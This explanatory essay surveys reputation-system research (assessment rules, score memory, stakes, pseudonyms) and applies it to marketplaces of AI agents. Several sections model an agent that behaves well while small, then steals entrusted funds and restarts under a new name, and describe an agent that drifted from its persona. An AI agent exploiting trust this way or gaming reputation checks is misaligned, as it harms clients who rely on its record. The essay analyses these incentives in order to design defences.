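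Under stern judging, disagreement between observers grows until they agree only as often as they would by chance. An observer using this rule approves of a donor who helps someone the observer considers good or refuses someone the observer considers bad. Two observers therefore disagree about a donor if they disagree about the recipient or if just one of them misreads the act, but not if both happen. If each observer misreads 5% of acts, the chance that just one does is 9.5%. Starting from full agreement, two observers who see every act agree about 90% of donors after one round of judgments, 83% after two and 56% after ten, with agreement then approaching 50%.

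Hilbe and colleagues found the same collapse in simulations with 90 agents. A third used one of the leading eight, a third always helped and a third never helped. Observers saw 90% of encounters and misread 5% of those they saw. After two million encounters, agents using stern judging were assigning reputations at random, and those using a rule called judging considered everybody bad.

Four of the rules, including simple standing and stern judging, were too lenient toward defectors. They give a bad agent a good reputation for refusing to cooperate with another bad agent, so defectors can improve their reputations by refusing to cooperate with one another. On average, agents using these rules considered between 31% and 50% of defectors good.

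Hilbe and colleagues then let strategies spread by imitation in a population of 50. Each of the leading eight competed separately with unconditional helping and unconditional refusal. The benefit of help was five times its cost.

- Consistent standing did best. Agents used it 89% of the time and refused everybody 11% of the time. Under this rule, every situation has exactly one act that earns a good reputation, and for two bad agents that act is helping.
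- A rule without a common name and one called staying lasted 30% and 24% of the time, and constant refusal prevailed for most of the rest. The population went through the familiar cycle of discriminators, unconditional helpers and defectors.
- The four rules that are kind to defectors each lasted less than 1% of the time.
- Judging shared the time equally with constant refusal. Nobody helped under either, because agents who used judging considered everyone bad.

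When Hilbe and colleagues varied the payoffs, the error rate and the chance of seeing an encounter, even consistent standing rarely produced an average cooperation rate above 65%. Agents in their main comparison saw 90% of encounters, and the basic condition requires them to know only 20% of records, but knowing the record isn't enough if observers interpret it differently.

The comparison was narrow, since each rule faced only two rivals and the leading eight never competed with one another. But disagreement spreads regardless of which rivals are present, so the result is a serious problem for any system in which agents keep their own lists.

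### Keeping opinions in line

A single public score solves the problem of disagreement. The score may still be wrong, but everybody makes the same error. If the public record wrongly lists Ben as bad, Anna can refuse him and keep her good reputation, because everybody else also thinks he is bad. The mistake harms Ben until he clears his name, but it doesn't spread to Anna. But one biased or careless validator can mislead everybody.

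Graded scores can help when opinions remain private, according to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023). With only two possible reputations, one misread act can turn a good agent into a bad one. If an observer instead adds or subtracts a point for each act and helps anyone with at least 0, an agent with 3 points still gets help after up to three misreadings. Accumulated points also protect agents that cheat. An agent with 5 points can refuse to help five times and still get help from this observer.

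A graded score can also let a population recover from a bad start. When reputation depends only on the last act, the share of good agents never changes if everybody is a discriminator and nobody makes mistakes. Nowak and Sigmund instead let scores be any whole number and had every agent help anyone with a score of at least 0. In their simulations, everybody eventually helped as long as no more than about 74% of agents started below 0, but nobody ever helps if all agents start below 0.

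Gossip can bring private opinions closer together and help people learn about acts they didn't see. It can also spread mistakes and lies, including lies meant to damage a rival. Takács and colleagues cite evidence that listeners protect themselves by giving more credit to gossip from several independent sources and by considering how the speaker is connected to the person discussed. As with panels of judges, extra sources help only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

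Agents may also ignore information from others when it becomes unreliable. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) mentions two simulation studies in which agents tended to do this. In those studies, agents could fake their own reputations or misrepresent those of others.

Agents can also combine reputation with their own experience. *Reputation or personal experience?* (2026), a post by researchers about their own simulations, describes a strategy called tolerant integrated reciprocity, in which an agent refuses to cooperate only if its partner has a bad reputation and has previously defected against it. This strategy sustained cooperation under more assessment rules than strategies based on reputation alone, and the difference was clearest when errors were common. It worked particularly well with standing, a rule that judges an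 agent badly only for refusing to help a recipient with a good reputation. The post gives no cooperation rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

Requiring two bad signals before refusing a partner could help because agents would refuse fewer honest partners by mistake. If reputation and experience are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, an agent refuses an honest partner 1% of the time instead of 10%. It also refuses a defector less often, 81% of the time instead of 90%, but that is still far more than the 20% needed to deter defection when b = 5 and c = 1.

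However, the strategy depends on partners meeting again. An agent has no bad experience of a stranger, so it helps every stranger regardless of reputation. A defector that never dealt with the same partner twice would always get help, so cooperation among strangers has to rely on reputation alone.

### Cooperation in groups

In a group, helping or refusing one member can affect all the others. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a public goods game. Each member of a randomly chosen group either pays 1 into a pot or keeps it. The pot is multiplied by a number R and divided equally among all members, whether or not they paid. With three members and R = 2, each makes a net gain of 1 if all of them pay. But a member who pays 1 gets only two thirds of it back, so each does better by keeping the money.

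Wei and colleagues checked all 262,144 combinations of assessment rule and strategy for groups of three. With R = 2 and error rates of 2%, 656 cooperative combinations could resist every rival strategy. Of these, 128 gave agents more than 91% of the highest possible payoff. When the researchers lowered R to 1.1, which makes cooperation much less rewarding, only those 128 remained stable.

All 128 follow a principle that Wei and colleagues call "all good, help; one bad, halt". Agents pay if both other members have good reputations. If exactly one of them is bad, a good agent keeps its money without harming its reputation. In groups of two, the same principle gives the leading eight.

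If good agents stopped contributing only when everyone else in their group was bad, a lone defector would prosper. A rare defector in a mostly good population nearly always joins two good agents, each of whom sees one good member and one bad. If both keep contributing, the defector earns 4/3 when R = 2, compared with 1 for an agent in a fully cooperative group. If both stop, it earns nothing. Groups with two bad members hardly ever form, so it makes little difference how a rule treats them.

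Under this principle, one bad member stops the good agents in a group from benefiting from cooperation with each other. The loss grows with the size of the group. If 5% of agents have bad reputations, an agent's partners are all good 90% of the time in a group of three, but only 63% of the time in a group of ten. The principle did best in the groups of three and four that Wei and colleagues analysed, but it is less clear how well it would work in large groups.

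### A tipping point

Following the principle doesn't guarantee cooperation. In 12 of the 128 combinations, the outcome depends on how many people start with good reputations. Above a tipping point, the population settles into cooperation, and below it, nearly everybody ends up with a bad reputation and nobody cooperates.

This happens because bad agents rarely regain their reputation when few agents are good. In the strictest of these combinations, a bad agent regains its reputation only by contributing in a group where both of the other members are good. It finds such a group 81% of the time when 90% of the population is good, but only 1% of the time when 10% is good.

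A simplified example shows where the tipping point comes from. Suppose observers wrongly give a bad reputation to 5% of the agents that deserve a good one, and make no other mistakes. If a share h of the population is good, then in each round

- a share 0.05 × h loses its good reputation, and
- a share 0.95 × h² × (1 − h) regains one.

Losses and recoveries of good reputations are equal when h, the share of agents with good reputations, is about 6% or about 94%. If h starts between these values, recoveries outnumber losses until it reaches about 94%. If it starts below about 6%, losses outnumber recoveries and good reputations die out.

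In pairs, a bad agent needs to meet only one good recipient, so h replaces h² in the formula. When good agents are rare, about 0.95 × h recover their reputation and only 0.05 × h lose it, so even a tiny share of good agents grows. Wei and colleagues therefore contrast groups with pairwise models, where reputations settle at the same level whatever the starting point. That contrast applies to models with two possible reputations and occasional errors. A pairwise model with graded scores and no errors can also have a tipping point, as the 74% limit in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations shows.

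A tipping point makes a collapse hard to reverse. If a period of bad judgments drives the share of good agents below it, bringing the error rate back to its old level won't restore cooperation. Something else has to raise enough reputations first.

Most of the successful combinations don't have this problem, because they let bad agents recover even when few good ones are around. The vulnerable ones had it only when observers' errors were very lopsided. In the main demonstration, observers were 500 times as likely to give an undeserved bad reputation as an undeserved good one. In the combination that Wei and colleagues examined further, the second outcome disappeared when this ratio was 20 or less.

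Undeserved good reputations make defectors harder to identify, but they also allow a collapsed population to recover. In the simplified example, the low outcome disappears if observers mistakenly give good reputations to one in 400 of the agents that deserve bad ones each round. A population would be most exposed to a lasting collapse if its validator often condemned honest agents and almost never cleared guilty ones.

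## How long past conduct should count

A score based only on recent conduct falls quickly when an agent cheats, but it also fluctuates more with luck. Counting conduct over a longer period makes the score steadier, but it can leave an established agent with little reason to keep behaving well.

### What one act of cheating costs

Suppose each unit of score earns an agent v per round, and one act of cheating lowers the recorded outcome by D. Under exponential smoothing, the next score is then λD lower than it would have been, and the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ in each later round. If the agent values a gain one round later at a fraction δ of the same gain now, its losses add up to

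vD × δλ / (1 − δ(1 − λ))

For an agent that cares equally about all future rounds (δ = 1), this loss comes to vD whatever the update weight. The weight affects only the timing of the loss, which matters because most agents care less about later losses. The table gives the loss as a share of vD for three degrees of patience. Its last column shows how much the score varies by chance when single outcomes have a standard deviation of σ.

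| Update weight λ | Loss, δ = 0.99 | Loss, δ = 0.95 | Loss, δ = 0.5 | Random variation in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.07σ |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.23σ |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.58σ |

Suppose a translator with a perfect score earns 10 more per round than one with a score of zero, and a failed job changes the outcome from 1 to 0. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, one failure reduces the translator's discounted future earnings by 1.6, 6.6 or 9.0 when the update weight λ is 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. A translator who could gain 5 by handing in unchecked machine output would therefore lose overall at the two higher weights but gain at the lowest. If reviewers catch only half of such jobs, the expected loss at λ = 0.1 falls to 3.3, which is less than the gain from cheating. The loss cannot exceed 9.5 at any update weight.

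Fast updating also punishes bad luck. If outcomes vary independently, the standard deviation of the score is

σ × √(λ / (2 − λ))

Suppose an honest translator gets 90% of jobs right and clients avoid anyone with a score below 0.7. With λ = 0.5, a single failure always takes the translator's score below 0.7, and the score is below that threshold in about 12% of rounds. With λ = 0.1, it is below the threshold in about 1% of rounds.

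Evolutionary selection can also act too soon. If agents copy whichever neighbour earned most in the latest round, they may copy defectors before defecting starts to hurt the defectors' own earnings. Danku, Perc and Szolnoki (2019), in *Knowing the past improves cooperation in the future*, simulated agents that judged success by a weighted average of past earnings. Two cooperating neighbours earned 1 each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 1.3 and the cooperator lost 0.1.

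In one comparison, two runs each started with a sizeable cluster of cooperators. Defectors took over when each round counted half as much as the one after it, which gave agents a memory of about six rounds. Cooperators took over when each round counted nine tenths as much as the next, which extended memory to 43 rounds. Averaging over more rounds reduced the advantage of a brief windfall, and defectors did badly once they had only other defectors around them. The agents remembered earnings rather than conduct, so the result concerns how people choose whom to imitate and does not show how long a public score should last.

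### An established name has little left to prove

If reputation is a running average, misconduct barely lowers it once the record is long. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, analysed the same problem for a manager whose employers set each period's wage in advance, based on the output they expect. Output is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and nobody, including the manager, knows how talented the manager is. A good result makes the manager look more talented and raises later wages, so the manager has a reason to work hard even without a bonus.

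Employers expect managers to work hard to look talented, and they allow for that effort when they estimate talent. Managers therefore can't fool them, but still have to work, because a worse result than expected would look like a lack of talent. Holmström likens this to a rat race.

If talent never changes, the incentive wears off. Suppose employers are initially as uncertain about the manager's talent as they are about the luck in one period's output. The first result then makes up half of their next estimate, and after n results each one makes up 1/(n + 1). With δ = 0.95, an extra unit of output in the first period adds 2.15 to the present value of later wages. In the tenth period it adds 0.86, in the hundredth 0.16 and in the thousandth 0.02. Effort is efficient when this return is 1, so the manager works too hard at first and hardly at all in the end. (These figures use the corrected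 formula from Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, which leaves Holmström's conclusions qualitatively unchanged.)

The incentive lasts if talent keeps changing at random. Old results then reveal less about the manager's present talent, and employers end up giving the latest result a constant weight λ. The return to effort settles at

δλ / (1 − δ(1 − λ))

This is the formula for the loss from cheating, with v and D both equal to 1. Its value stays below 1 for anybody who discounts the future, so effort stays below the efficient level. Holmström concludes that concern for reputation makes managers work efficiently only under quite restrictive conditions, whereas the economist Eugene Fama had argued that it would often be enough.

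In this model employers choose λ to get the best forecast, not to motivate anyone. The best weight depends on how much talent shifts each period relative to how much luck moves the result. It is 0.1 if the shift in talent is typically about a tenth as large as the effect of luck, and 0.5 if it is about 70% as large. When agents change slowly, the most accurate score therefore has a long memory and deters little. A platform that wants more deterrence has to accept a less accurate score or add a separate penalty.

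### Noisy results eventually expose an opportunist

Doubts about an agent may concern its honesty instead of its talent. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) models a long-lived agent, such as a seller, that deals with a series of buyers who each buy once. The seller is either committed, and always makes an effort, or opportunistic, and does whatever pays best over time. In the paper's example, a trusted seller earns 2 if it makes an effort and 3 if it doesn't, while an untrusted seller earns 0 or 1, respectively. Buyers trust the seller only if they think it is at least 50% likely to make an effort.

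An opportunistic seller can benefit from imitating a committed one. Fudenberg and Levine showed earlier that if buyers see even a small chance that the seller is committed, a sufficiently patient opportunist can expect to average almost 2 per round. Cripps and colleagues prove that this benefit is temporary, because in every equilibrium, buyers facing an opportunistic seller eventually become practically certain that the seller is not committed.

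An opportunist must cut corners at least some of the time, and buyers can see this over a long record. If buyers believed that both types of seller always made an effort, they would put every bad result down to luck. A bad result would then not hurt the seller, so an opportunist would stop making an effort.

Suppose effort produces a good result 90% of the time and cutting corners does so 50% of the time. An opportunist that cuts corners on one job in ten gets good results 86% of the time. Buyers who know these rates, and are 90% sure that a seller is committed to always making the effort, are still 87% sure after one bad result. If the seller is in fact an opportunist, they would typically be only 10% sure after about 550 results.

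The theorem needs several conditions.

- Results are noisy, so any result can follow any action.
- A long enough run of results would reveal how often the seller makes an effort.
- Buyers have a single best response to a committed seller, and an opportunist facing that response would gain in the short run by behaving differently.
- The seller's type never changes, and buyers can see the whole record of results.

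This result depends on buyers having only noisy evidence of effort. If they could see effort directly, one lapse would expose an opportunist, and the fear of exposure could keep it honest forever.

The proof doesn't establish how long exposure takes. In the example, a seller that retires after 100 jobs would probably keep most of its reputation. Some trust can also survive exposure, because buyers can still reward a known opportunist for recent good results. A formula Cripps and colleagues give for their example implies that, with success rates of 90% and 50%, a patient seller could still earn up to 1.75 per round this way. The seller loses only the extra income it earned while buyers thought it might be committed.

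### Letting old records go

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a seller's reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing buyers' doubts about the seller, such as the changing talent in Holmström's model. A translation firm, for example, may change hands or lose its best staff, so buyers can never be quite sure from its past work how good the next job will be.

When records are permanent, however, changes in sellers' quality can shut down a market. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) models sellers that switch between good and bad at random, and buyers who pay what they expect a product to be worth. Suppose a good product is worth 2, a bad one is worth nothing, and each costs the seller 1. If 30% of sellers are good, a seller whose latest rating is bad is never more than 30% likely to have become good, so buyers will offer it at most 0.6. That doesn't cover the seller's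 costs, so it never sells again and can't earn a new rating. Since every good seller turns bad at some point, trade eventually stops.

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo recommend keeping bad ratings for a long time and deleting good ones quickly, or never recording good ones. Suppose each seller's quality is redrawn about once a year and active sellers make ten sales a year. If the platform shows bad ratings for a year and hides good ones, about 76% of the sellers without a visible rating are good. Products from these unrated sellers are worth 1.52 on average, so they can be sold at a profit. A serious drawback is that about 71% of all sellers, including about a quarter of the good ones, are waiting for a bad rating to expire at any one time.

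Hiding good ratings helps because it keeps good sellers in the same pool as unknown ones. This makes buyers willing to try sellers from that pool, and each purchase produces information that later buyers can use. A buyer who could pick out the proven sellers would have no reason to try the unknown ones.

Elul and Gottardi, cited by Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, favour the opposite policy of forgetting borrowers' defaults and remembering successful repayments forever. That policy would close the market in the example above, where average quality is low. When average quality is high, trade can continue under a wide range of policies, including having no records. A platform should therefore find out whether an unknown agent is worth dealing with before it decides which ratings to delete.

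In *Sustainable reputations with rating systems* (Ekmekci, 2011), a central operator sees every result but announces only one of a limited number of ratings. Ekmekci shows that a suitable system of this kind can preserve reputation effects that would disappear if buyers saw the full history. For example, a seller could lose its top rating after a bad result, whether it had made 50 sales or 50,000. Rounding a running average to the nearest half star wouldn't do this, because one result hardly moves the average of a long record. Some of the systems Ekmekci constructs make almost all buyers better off but the seller worse off.

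A simpler option is to show only a fixed number of a seller's most recent outcomes. Liu and Skrzypacz, in *Limited Records and Reputation*, find that an opportunistic seller with a clean record then exploits a buyer who trusts it, behaves well until that act drops out of the record, and exploits another. If it cheats every time its record is clean, it cheats 1 buyer in 11 when buyers see 10 outcomes and 1 in 51 when they see 50.

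Buyers may still deal with a seller while its bad act is visible. A buyer who sees the act knows that the seller is an opportunist, but also that the seller now needs good outcomes to clean up its record, so trust returns gradually. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a "reputation bubble", in which informed buyers benefit from the seller's good behaviour and a later, less informed buyer bears the loss.

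With smoothing, a bad act fades gradually instead of suddenly dropping out of the score, and smoothing can deter cheating slightly more for the same amount of random variation. A plain average of the last 19 outcomes has the same random variation as a smoothed score with λ = 0.1. With δ = 0.95, the loss from one act of cheating is 0.62 of vD under the plain average and 0.66 under smoothing.

Memory can also be too short to support a reputation. *Essays on reputation and repeated games* examines buyers who look at randomly chosen past periods and are less likely to look at older ones. If that likelihood falls faster than a fairly lax threshold, the seller acts as if only the present mattered. Because the smoothing formula holds v constant, it seems to imply the reverse, with the cost of cheating rising as memory gets shorter. But clients have less reason to pay for a good score that depends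 on only two or three jobs.

### When a reputation fades to "unknown"

Some systems treat an agent as unknown when there is no recent evidence about it. Kim and Murase compare such systems with one in which observers miss some acts but every agent keeps its old reputation until somebody sees it act again.

In one model, the conditions for cooperation stay the same even if observers miss some acts. If they see one act in four, a refusal to help is only a quarter as likely to damage the donor's reputation, but the damage lasts four times as long on average, so the expected loss is the same. This holds only if agents stay long enough to be reassessed, because an agent that expects to leave before then has no reason to earn back a good name.

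Cooperation is harder to sustain when reputations fade. If donors can tell whether a recipient is good or bad with probability q, and otherwise see "unknown", stable full cooperation requires q > c/b, where c is what a donor gives up by helping and b is what the recipient gains. Donors must also help unknown recipients, and observers must approve of that help and condemn donors who refuse it. Kim and Murase compare this rule to the legal principle "innocent until proven guilty". If donors knew only half of all reputations and refused everyone else, half of all recipients would get nothing even if nobody cheated.

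Cairn, the rating service for AI agents, leaves tools without enough ratings out of its recommendations. That protects users from untested tools, but it also makes it harder for a good new tool to get the ratings it needs. A policy more generous to newcomers would also help agents that have just abandoned a name with a bad reputation.

Punishment can partly make up for fading reputations. In Kim and Murase's model, donors can give up some of their own payoff to reduce a bad recipient's. If punishing lowers the donor's payoff by 0.5 and the recipient's by 4, cooperation with b = 5 and c = 1 requires donors to recognise only about 11% of reputations instead of 20%. Donors rarely have to punish, because almost nobody has a bad reputation. But if validators often give honest agents bad reputations by mistake, donors punish those agents too, and everybody can end up worse off than if nobody cooperated.

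The model assumes that everybody agrees on who is unknown, which Kim and Murase call a strong idealisation. When agents keep their own lists, missing observations also add to the disagreements that undermine cooperation.

### Forgiving an error

A bad reputation has to last long enough to make cheating unprofitable, and any further time mainly harms agents that made honest mistakes. Suppose good standing is worth 2 per round, δ = 0.95, and others refuse to deal with a cheat for a fixed number of rounds. One round is enough to deter an agent that would gain 1 by cheating, and six rounds are enough for a gain of 10. An agent excluded permanently loses only 38, so exclusion cannot deter cheating that gains more than that.

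An honest agent that fails by accident in 2% of the rounds it works will spend 2% of its time excluded if each exclusion lasts one round, and 11% if each lasts six. If exclusion is permanent, the agent will be excluded after 50 rounds on average.

An agent excluded for a fixed time can recover by waiting, whereas the leading eight assessment rules make it earn back its reputation by helping someone with a good reputation. When reputations are public, rules like these can cope with a fair number of mistakes. Kim and Murase give a formula for two of the eight. If agents fail to give 5% of the help they intend, observers mistake 5% of refusals for help, and 5% of verdicts are recorded as their opposite, then by this formula cooperation is stable as long as b is more than about 1.23 times c. But an agent can recover through good conduct only if somebody gives it another chance. If it can never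 get another job, it has no reputation left to protect and no reason to behave well.

How forgiving donors should be depends on the assessment rule. In *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation*, Xia, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno (2020) simulated agents on a grid, each with a score that combined its latest act with the average of its last M acts. Donors who used the score helped only recipients whose score exceeded a threshold. If both parts count equally and M is 5, one mistake lowers a flawless agent's score from 1 to 0.4. The score rises to 0.9 for the next four rounds and then returns to 1. A donor with a threshold of 0.3 would overlook the mistake, one with a threshold of 0.5 would refuse help for one round, and one with a threshold of 0.95 for five.

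Stricter thresholds reduced cooperation under most of the rules Xia and colleagues tried. Under image scoring, for example, discriminators lower their own scores by refusing cheats, so a high threshold makes them refuse one another too. Stricter thresholds increased cooperation under simple standing, probably because agents get a bad mark only for refusing a good recipient, which makes a low score better evidence of cheating.

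## Cashing in a good reputation and starting again

In the examples so far, an agent gained the same amount by cheating whether its score was good or bad, but a better score often raises the gain. A trading agent that nobody trusts handles little money and can steal little. As its score improves, clients entrust it with more, so it earns more in fees and could also steal more. If the agent can come back under a new name, it may decide to take the money.

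### One theft against one round of honest work

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that faces this choice every round. The agent's standing consists of a score and the depth of its record, meaning how much recent evidence supports the score. Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine v, the volume of business clients entrust to the agent. A high score based on three jobs attracts less business than the same score based on 300. In the paper's numerical version, v is the square root of score times depth.

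An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of volume and chooses how much effort to put into quality, which raises its future score. A thief takes a share θ of the volume, pays a cost r to restart, and begins the next round with almost no score or record. The platform may also require a stake, which is a deposit of k per unit of volume, and confiscate ("slash") it after a theft. Each round, locking up the deposit costs the agent a fraction a of its value, because the agent could have used that money elsewhere.

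In the current round, theft therefore yields (θ − k)v − r, and honest work yields (f − ak)v before the cost of effort. Theft beats a round of honest work if

(θ − f − k(1 − a))v > r

Suppose a thief can take 80% of the volume (θ = 0.8), the fee is 5% (f = 0.05), the stake is 30% (k = 0.3), locking it up costs 2% per round (a = 0.02), the volume is 1 and restarting costs 0.1. The left side is then 0.456, so theft pays, as it would at any volume above about 0.22. At full volume, the stake would have to exceed about 0.66 to make theft unprofitable, or 0.71 if honest work also took effort worth 0.05.

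### What the thief gives up

The short-run condition ignores future income. To include it, Gatta and colleagues compare the total discounted value of stealing now with that of working honestly now, assuming that the agent makes the best choice in every later round. They call the difference the temptation to deviate. They prove that an agent's total value never falls as its score or the depth of its record rises. The temptation, however, can rise or fall as reputation grows.

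The clearest results are for reputations that change very slowly. With δ as the discount factor, temptation rises with reputation if

θ − k > (f − ak) / (1 − δ)

The left side is what a thief keeps from one more unit of volume after losing the stake. The right side is what an honest agent earns from that unit, now and in all later rounds. With the numbers above, the thief keeps 0.5. If δ = 0.95, the honest agent earns 0.88, so a better reputation makes theft less tempting. If δ = 0.9, the honest agent earns only 0.44, so a better reputation makes theft more tempting.

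Theft can become more tempting without becoming the better choice. With δ = 0.9, even an agent with full volume does slightly better by staying honest, because the restart cost of 0.1 outweighs the small gain from theft. With δ = 0.85 and a new name that attracts a volume of 0.01, theft becomes the better choice once the agent's volume passes about 0.47. Such an agent would behave well while it was small and steal once it had become a major trader. A platform that watched new agents closely and relaxed as they grew would be watching them least when they had the most reason to steal.

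These figures assume that the thief's new reputation hardly grows. If the thief can rebuild it quickly, theft becomes more attractive. Suppose a thief gets no business for some rounds and then gets all of it back. An agent with δ = 0.95 and a stake of 0.3 stays honest only if this gap lasts at least 11 rounds, or at least 23 without a stake.

Depth makes an agent's volume recover more slowly than its score. In the paper's numerical version, suppose score and depth both start at 0.01 and have an update weight of 0.1, and the agent always delivers top quality. The agent reaches a score of 0.9 after 22 rounds, but it then attracts only 66% of the full volume because its record is still thin. It needs 45 rounds to attract 90%.

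A thief might also keep its old name. If the platform treats a theft as one bad outcome with an update weight of 0.1, a perfect score drops to 0.9, the record stays as deep as before, and the agent's business falls by only about 5%. Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically and found that thieves who had to start again under a new name generally had less reason to steal than those who could keep the old one. But a thief that can choose will take the better option, so the platform has to make a theft destroy the old score and make reputation under a new name slow to build.

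In the numerical results, the simple formula matched the full solution closely when each update changed the score and depth by a thousandth of the remaining gap. As updates became faster, the match worsened, and temptation rose with reputation in some parts of the range and fell in others. A platform with a fast-moving score therefore can't rely on the formula to predict whether its small or large agents are more likely to steal.

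### What a stake adds, and what it costs

A stake usually deters theft, but honest agents have to keep money locked up for as long as they work. An agent that never steals pays ak per unit of volume every round, or ak/(1 − δ) over time. If a is greater than 1 − δ, this is more than the k it would lose by stealing once. With a = 0.02, that happens when δ exceeds 0.98.

For such a patient agent, a larger stake can make theft more tempting at high volumes. Gatta and colleagues show that when reputations barely change, this temptation never turns an honest agent into a thief, as long as a is smaller than the fee f. Agents patient enough to mind the repeated cost also value their future fees enough to stay honest. This guarantee would no longer hold if the stake were so large and expensive that it used up the whole fee.

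The stake also affects agents that never steal. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger stake never raises the quality of work these agents choose and may lower it. In the example, a stake of 0.3 reduces the net fee from 0.05 to 0.044, and a stake of 0.66 reduces it to about 0.037. New business is then less profitable, so the agent has less reason to attract it with good work. Paying interest on the deposit, or accepting assets with few other uses, would reduce this effect.

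Quality also tends to fall as the score rises, because each further improvement brings in less new business. Quality tends to rise with the depth of the record, because a good score attracts more business when more evidence supports it. Holmström's manager, by contrast, stops working hard as the record grows. The results differ because a new result in this model moves the score by the same share however deep the record is.

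The paper advises platforms to set the stake as low as they can while still preventing theft. One option it mentions is the short-run threshold, 0.66 in the example, but that can be far more than necessary. With δ = 0.95 and a reputation that a thief could never rebuild, future fees would be worth 1.0 even without a stake, compared with about 0.7 from stealing, so a stake of 0.66 would only tie up money and reduce quality.

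For other agents, a stake of 0.66 could be far too low, because the model assumes that the platform always slashes a thief's stake. If the platform can prove only half of all thefts, the short-run threshold rises to about 1.35, so an agent would have to deposit more than the money it handles. If the platform wrongly slashed an honest agent's stake of 0.66 in one round out of 100, the agent would lose about 18% of its net fee on average. Slashing a stake therefore needs validation at least as careful as changing a score does.

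Reducing what an agent can steal may be cheaper. Gatta and colleagues describe a proposed escrow standard in which a client pays for a task in advance, but the agent receives the money only after an evaluator approves the work. If escrow cut θ from 0.8 to 0.2, the short-run threshold for the stake would fall from 0.66 to about 0.05. But escrow depends on a competent evaluator, and it doesn't help when the agent must control a client's money to do the job.

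### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap names

Honest newcomers and returning thieves both start with unknown names, so any penalty for starting again affects the newcomers too. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) ask whether a community can avoid penalizing honest newcomers. In their model, players meet at random in each round and can see the full history of each other's current name. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. When only one player defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. In every round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them.

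If names are permanent, players can trust newcomers and punish anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. Everybody then cooperates, as long as no more than half the players leave each round. This arrangement fails if new names are free, because a player can defect, take a new name and be trusted again as a newcomer, earning 2 in every round instead of 1.

Players could threaten to defect forever once anybody has defected. In theory this threat can sustain cooperation even when players can change names at will, but one mistake would end all cooperation. If 1,000 players each defected by accident once in 1,000 rounds, cooperation would last less than two rounds on average. Friedman and Resnick also consider distrusting newcomers only after an established player has misbehaved. In principle this treats newcomers better, but a few malicious players or occasional errors would trigger the distrust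 repeatedly.

In the more robust arrangement, newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players for a while, so a player with a good name has something to lose by abandoning it. Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large, names are free and players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium produces substantially more cooperation than this one.

Suppose established players exploit newcomers for one round and all other pairs cooperate. If 5% of the players are new each round, a newcomer loses 0.9 on average in the first round, while an established player earns 1.05. An established player who cheated another would gain 1 now but owe dues again, and so would earn 1.95 less in the next round if it stayed for another round. The average payoff across all players falls from 1 to about 0.95, and would fall to 0.79 if 30% of players were new. Players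 who stay for 20 rounds recover about half of their dues by exploiting later newcomers, while those who leave after one round recover nothing.

Distrust can damage a community in ways that these payoffs leave out. Friedman and Resnick quote a report on an online support group of about 400 parents of premature infants. A girl who said she was 15 deceived the group for months. Afterwards many parents stopped posting, and members agreed to give a coordinator information to check that they were parents. The suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

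An entry fee can replace the dues: each new name then costs money, so established players can trust newcomers straight away. But a fee high enough to deter name changes may exclude people who expect little benefit from joining. A slow registration process has a similar effect but wastes everybody's time, whereas a fee passes the money to somebody else. A stake works like an entry fee that honest agents get back. If it is large enough to make theft unprofitable even in the short run, clients can trust a newcomer with money straight away, though only newcomers with enough capital can join.

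Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An issuer gives each person only one identifier per community, so members can't escape their record, and the identifier doesn't reveal who they are. For software agents, the issuer would have to limit identifiers per owner, because an owner can start any number of agents. ERC-8004, a proposed public registry of AI agents, gives each agent a lasting name but doesn't tie it to a verified owner.

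### The same name, a different agent

Even a permanent name can mislead if the agent behind it changes. Gatta and colleagues note that the registry represents each agent's identity as a blockchain token. Owners can transfer such tokens, so a buyer could acquire a good record without earning it.

In the example with a stake of 0.3, whether a thief would outbid an honest buyer for a name depends on the honest buyer's δ. A name with full volume is worth 0.5 to a thief, 0.88 to an honest buyer with δ = 0.95, and 0.44 to one with δ = 0.9. A market for names would therefore pass good records to honest buyers if their δ is 0.95, but to thieves if it is 0.9. An honest owner who is retiring has no financial reason to care which kind of buyer gets the name.

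The possibility of a sale can also improve behaviour, because without it an owner who is about to leave has nothing to lose by cheating. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Tadelis in which owners behave well until the end because they can privately sell a good name. In another of his models, names pass from more skilled to less skilled owners, which makes a name a weaker sign of skill but not a worthless one. A platform that reset the score after every sale would protect clients from unearned reputations, but it would also remove the departing owner's reason to keep behaving well.

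An owner can also replace the model without selling anything. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists this among the threats to systems that identify agents, along with owners who deny responsibility for what their agents do. Suppose an agent gets 95% of its first 1,000 jobs right, and its owner then switches to a cheaper model that gets 70% right. After 50 more jobs, the running average would typically still be about 94%. A smoothed score with an update weight of 0.1 would fall to about 79% after ten jobs, but the owner would still have saved money on them.

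Behaviour under one name can change even if the model stays the same. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) investigates an AI agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The software gave the agent its persona instructions when it started a session but not when it resumed one, and the agent lost track of which character it was supposed to play. The researchers reconstructed the incident with the same version of the model and varied how often the software repeated the instructions. A record that an agent earned with its instructions is weaker evidence of how the same model will behave without them.

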